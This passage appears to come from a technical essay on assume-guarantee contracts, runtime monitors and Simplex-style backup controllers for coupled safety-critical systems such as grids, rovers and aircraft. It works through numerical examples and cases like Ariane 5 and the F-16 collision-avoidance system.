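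| Grid: Spain and Portugal, 2025 | active and reactive power, voltage | grid code, reserves, automatic defence plans | enough plants and reactors hold the voltage down | a fast response to voltage at every moment, wider margins, verified settings |
| Grid: data centres, 2024 and 2026 | load, voltage dips and rises | customers' protection settings, reconnection practice | large loads stay connected through brief faults | limits on the dips from the operator and ride-through from the customer |
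| Supply chains: Japan, 2011 | goods, orders, payments | delivery terms, inventories | separate suppliers fail separately and recover before stocks run out | recovery times, and disclosure of shared sources |
| Laboratories: Pirbright, 2007 | air, water, waste, people, samples | containment rules, waste treatment | everything in the drain reaches the treatment plant | an owner, a budget and tests for the pipe, and a limit on the amount of virus |
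| Markets: gilts, 2022 | orders, prices, collateral | margin rules, borrowing limits, trading halts | each fund can sell when it needs to | a limit on joint forced sales or larger buffers, valid however participants respond |

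## Who notices when an assumption fails, and what happens then?

A contract promises nothing once its assumption is false, and the owner may not notice. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, therefore extend the contract "if A holds, G holds" with an alarm:

(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ alarm)

Before a system goes into use, engineers can prove that a component meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds. Checking whether the assumption holds during operation requires a *runtime monitor*, a device or program built for that purpose.

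The owners must also agree on what happens after the alarm. *Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) gives the example of a car park where robot valets fetch the cars. The operator guarantees a maximum waiting time, assuming that every valet works at a certain speed. If one car has a flat tyre, the assumption fails, and the contract allows all the other valets to stop working. Phan-Minh's alternative, a *reactive contract*, lists several assumptions with a guarantee for each. When conditions change, the system must meet the guarantee for the new conditions.

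For the two coupled domains with c = 0.3, the first owner could guarantee a deviation of at most 5 while the neighbour stays within 5, and at most 8 while the neighbour is between 5 and 10. Phan-Minh doesn't let the assumptions overlap at the start, because it must be clear which guarantee applies. He also requires the system to meet the new guarantee as soon as the assumption changes. That works when the neighbour goes above 5, since the first domain's deviation needs time to grow from 5 towards 8. When the neighbour comes back within 5, the first domain's deviation may still be near 8, so the owner can only promise something like "any excess over 5 at least halves every minute".

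### How much time is there to react?

Suppose the first domain is at its bound of 5 when a fault pushes the neighbour's deviation to 16 and keeps it there. With the outside disturbance at its maximum of 1, the first domain's deviation becomes:

- after one minute, 0.5·5 + 0.3·16 + 1 = 8.3
- after two minutes, 0.5·8.3 + 0.3·16 + 1 = 9.95
- after three minutes, 0.5·9.95 + 0.3·16 + 1 = 10.775

The safe limit is 10, so the response must take effect before the third step. The owner has two minutes to read the neighbour's deviation, rule out a faulty reading, choose a response and move any valves or switches. The budget depends on the size of the jump:

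| Neighbour jumps to | After 1 minute | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.5 | no limit |
| 14 | 7.7 | 9.05 | 9.73 | 10.06 | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 8.3 | 9.95 | 10.78 | | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 9.5 | 11.75 | | | 1 minute |
| 25 | 11 | | | | none |

This suggests two thresholds. A neighbour above 5 has broken its contract, and the owner should report it. A drastic response can wait until the neighbour reaches about 13.3, because the first domain stays within 10 up to that point. If the neighbour can jump beyond about 21.7, a monitor that responds only after the jump is too late, so the owner needs a permanent limiter on the connection or more distance from the limit in normal operation.

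A mild response may be enough. If the owner weakens the coupling from 0.3 to 0.25 before the third step, the deviation goes from 9.95 to 9.975 and never exceeds 10, provided the neighbour's deviation stays at or below 16.

### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

Engineers often automate the response with the *Simplex architecture*. A main controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system. A monitor watches it and hands control to a simpler backup controller when necessary. Ammann expects some of ARIA's later applications to take this form, with a proof that covers all three parts together.

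The proof concerns the moment of switching. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that the backup can still keep acceptable. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but no controller can save it. States from which the backup can keep the system safe are called *recoverable*. Someone has to prove three things:

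1. Once in control, the backup keeps the system in recoverable states forever.
2. The system starts in a recoverable state.
3. If the monitor leaves the main controller in charge, the system stays recoverable until the next check, whatever the main controller does.

Safety then follows by induction over time. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so the owner can replace it without a new proof.

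The third condition makes the monitor switch earlier than one might expect. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks every half second, and the main controller might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks. By the next check, the car could have travelled 10.4 metres and be going fast enough to need another 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake if the wall is less than 56.6 metres away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut that shrinks the recoverable region by the maximum rate at which the state can change, multiplied by the time between checks.

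The monitor can compute the decision quickly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculated safe regions in advance for a small wheeled robot with several backup controllers. In operation, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. It is harder to keep the monitor from taking control from the main controller too early, because calculated safe regions are usually smaller than the real ones. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the region that fits the current conditions.

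The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, control may switch rapidly back and forth and wear out the machinery. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* designs, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition holds, such as an operator's approval.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, so the monitor and the backup have to work correctly. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996, had two identical motion-measuring units. Both ran software from Ariane 4, and a value linked to horizontal speed grew too large for that software to handle. When the active unit failed, the computer could not switch to the spare, which had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

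In some designs the backup needs no advance proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The backup keeps producing plans, and the system follows the main controller only while it has a checked plan to fall back on. If the next plan fails the check, the system carries out the last plan that passed. This allows even a neural network to serve as the backup, but the checker and its model of the world still have to be right.

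### A backup can endanger the neighbours

Suppose the first owner responds to the jump to 16 by diverting the neighbour's influence into a third domain, which follows x₃ := 0.5·x₃ + w₃ and normally stays within 2. Reducing the coupling from 0.3 to 0.25 diverts 0.05·16 = 0.8 a minute, and the third domain stays within (1 + 0.8)/0.5 = 3.6. Cutting the coupling completely protects the first domain better, but it diverts 0.3·16 = 4.8 a minute. The third domain's deviation then approaches (1 + 4.8)/0.5 = 11.6, beyond its limit of 10, which makes the whole system unsafe.

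Similarly, when the data centres in Virginia switched to backup power, they pushed up the grid's voltage. A contract must therefore also limit what a component may do to its neighbours while its backup is in control.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine backup controllers with assume-guarantee contracts. They require the system to be safe even if every component switches to its backup. They also introduce *coordinated switching*, in which one component's switch forces another's. In their example, a rover has to visit a series of targets without running out of power. Its planning component turns back to the last charging station when the battery level B falls to

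B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + ε)·F

E₁ is the most energy the rover can use before the next decision, E₂ is the energy for turning round, and E₃ is the energy for driving back over the stretch covered before that decision. F is the energy spent since the last station, and ε allows for errors on the way back. The planner can't retrace the route itself, so it relies on the navigation component's guarantee that the return uses at most (1 + ε)·F. Only navigation's backup controller provides that guarantee, so when the planner switches, navigation has to switch to its backup controller too.

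In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. Phan and colleagues take the small remainder as a sign that the rule is not too cautious. But they set ε to zero, which assumes perfect movement and measurement, and a real rover would need a larger reserve.

### What pilots taught designers about false alarms

The best documented experience comes from fighter aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

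The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. To find out when pilots consider an intervention unnecessary, researchers asked them to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain. The system also stays inactive during aerial refuelling and when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

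This is strong evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can save lives. But connected domains react to each other, unlike the ground below an aircraft, and their owners may disagree about when an intervention is justified.

A monitor that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would disconnect the domains needlessly about five times a year. Waiting for a second high reading would nearly eliminate these errors if they were independent, but a stuck sensor gives the same wrong reading again. The wait also uses one of the two minutes available in the coupled example.

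### Assumptions that a monitor cannot check

A monitor checks only what reaches it. Sokolsky and colleagues show this with a program that adds up the distance travelled from a list of GPS readings, each with a time, a latitude and a longitude on its own line. One version reads the numbers one by one, and the other reads a line at a time:

| Change in the input | Reads number by number | Reads line by line |
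|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds altitude | misreads the data, and the monitor raises alarms | unaffected |
| The line breaks disappear | unaffected | uses only the first reading, with no alarm |

In the last case, every value the program receives is within its permitted range, so the monitor finds nothing wrong even though the distance is incorrect. A final entry giving the number of readings would let the monitor detect the loss. Owners of connected domains can add similar redundancy to their data, and should treat a lack of data from a neighbouring domain as a possible violation.

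Assumptions about rare events are harder to check. Suppose a contract assumes that a dam fails at most once in 1,000 years, but the real rate is once in 100. There is still a 90% chance of ten years without a failure, so a decade without one does little to distinguish the two rates. Inspecting the dam is more informative.

Some monitors depend on AI themselves. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI speculative because they think nobody understands AI components well enough to prove them free of faults. They would surround such components with simpler guards and backups. ARIA proposes much the same arrangement, so the two sides are closer on this point than the criticism suggests. However, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to recognise other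 vehicles. Such a guard could miss the same pedestrian as the main controller, a risk that is easier to avoid on a cable or a pipe, where the guard can use an ordinary meter.

### How industry approves parts in advance

Car makers already buy parts that suppliers developed and checked under stated assumptions. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. A supplier may design a motor controller before any particular car exists, so it writes down the safety requirements and operating conditions it expects and shows that the controller is safe under them. The car maker must then confirm that these assumptions hold in its vehicle. If one doesn't, someone has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

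Experts on each part still have to supply the evidence. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) points out that a contract only specifies what they have to show.

Rushby's *Modular Certification*, a 2002 report for NASA, applied assume-guarantee reasoning to the approval of aircraft software. Ordinary contracts describe working parts, but a certifier must also consider failures, so Rushby separates normal from abnormal assumptions and guarantees. A component must function safely, deliver what it guarantees, and fail in a controlled way so that neighbouring components can handle the failure. For the gas network and the power station, the abnormal guarantee might be that pressure falls by at most 1 bar a minute after a compressor fails, which gives the station time to shut down.

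These approvals happen before operation. Conditional safety certificates, which *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) credits to Schneider and colleagues, leave the final check until operation. According to *WAP* (2021), a paper on machine-readable safety documents, experts or authorised bodies check the safety argument during development and issue a certificate with several variants. Each variant lists a guarantee and the demands the environment must meet for it to hold. When systems connect, software determines which demands are met.

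For the first of the coupled domains, the certificate could guarantee 5 if the neighbour certifies 5, and 8 if the neighbour certifies 10. With no certificate from the neighbour, the owner could keep the domains apart and guarantee 2. This is more credible than generating a safety case on the spot, because the software only selects among arguments that people have already reviewed. But a false certificate from the neighbour would make the software select the wrong argument, so the owner still needs a monitor.

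### Who writes the contract, and who is at fault?

On a grid, the operator usually drafts the connection rules and a regulator approves them. In the car industry, ISO 26262 requires customer and supplier to agree who does which safety work and what information they exchange. Two independent domains may have no one to set such terms, and then a part like the drain at Pirbright can end up without a guarantee. Someone has to be responsible for the safety of the combined system and for checking that the separate contracts achieve it.

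A joint decision can still be wrong. The inquiry into the Ariane 5 accident found that the partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the measuring units. They had also agreed at several contractual levels to leave some software variables unprotected against overflow. The assumption about horizontal speed came from Ariane 4, and nobody tested the units against Ariane 5's faster trajectory.

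When both sides break a contract, Abadi and Lamport's extra step suggests that the side that broke its guarantee first is at fault. To tell which side was first, the owners need records timestamped by synchronised clocks. After the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, investigators had to line up thousands of records timestamped by clocks that didn't match, and the official inquiry recommended time-synchronised recorders.

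The test can also excuse a failure that the neighbour's breach did not cause. If the neighbour's deviation reaches 6 for one minute, it can raise the first domain's from 5 to at most 0.5·5 + 0.3·6 + 1 = 5.3. If the first domain then reaches 12, its owner could point out that the neighbour broke the contract first, although that breach cannot explain a deviation of 12. A reactive contract is fairer, because the first domain must still stay within 8 while the neighbour is between 5 and 10. If both sides fail in the same step, the order of failure cannot determine who is responsible, and the contract needs a rule for sharing the cost.

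### Announcing a change

A new component needs no approval from the neighbours if its contract refines the old one. Any other change does, even a sensor upgrade that adds useful data, as the GPS example shows. A workable rule would keep the old contract in force until every affected neighbour has had time to redo its proofs and has accepted the new contract. If a fault forces a sudden change, the owner should announce it at once and fall back on a guarantee agreed in advance.

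If the evidence that a controller meets its contract came from testing its AI model, the owner has to test again after updating the model. The owner may overlook this because the contract hasn't changed. A hard limiter avoids the need to retest, as long as the update doesn't change the limiter.

### Checking a proof without seeing the model

Ammann writes that a proof's value is limited by who is willing to act on it. A regulator or neighbour who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system actually in use. An inspector can check software by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed program with the one named in the proof. Physical equipment has no such fingerprint, and after the blackout in Spain, investigators found many protection settings that differed from the requirements.

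The proof may also contain trade secrets. Suppose the first owner wants to show that its domain stays within 5 if the neighbour does, without revealing how strong its controls are. If r is the fraction of the deviation left after a minute, c the coupling and w the largest disturbance, the claim requires

5r + 5c + w ≤ 5

With r = 0.5, c = 0.3 and w = 1, both sides equal 5. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method, the owner could convince the neighbour that its secret numbers satisfy this inequality without disclosing them. The owner would first commit to the numbers, as if putting them in a sealed envelope, so it can't change them later. Ammann also mentions software supply-chain security methods and confidential computing, in which a protected processor could run the check on data that outsiders cannot read. She says adapting these techniques to proofs of this size and kind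 needs further work.

Cryptography cannot show that the sealed numbers describe the real plant. If the true value of r is 0.6, the left-hand side is 5.5 and the guarantee fails, even though the proof for r = 0.5 was correct. A trusted inspector could measure r and compare it with the sealed value. The neighbour can also keep watching the interface. If the first domain reaches 5.3 while the neighbour has always stayed within 5, either the sealed numbers are wrong or the outside disturbance was larger than assumed.
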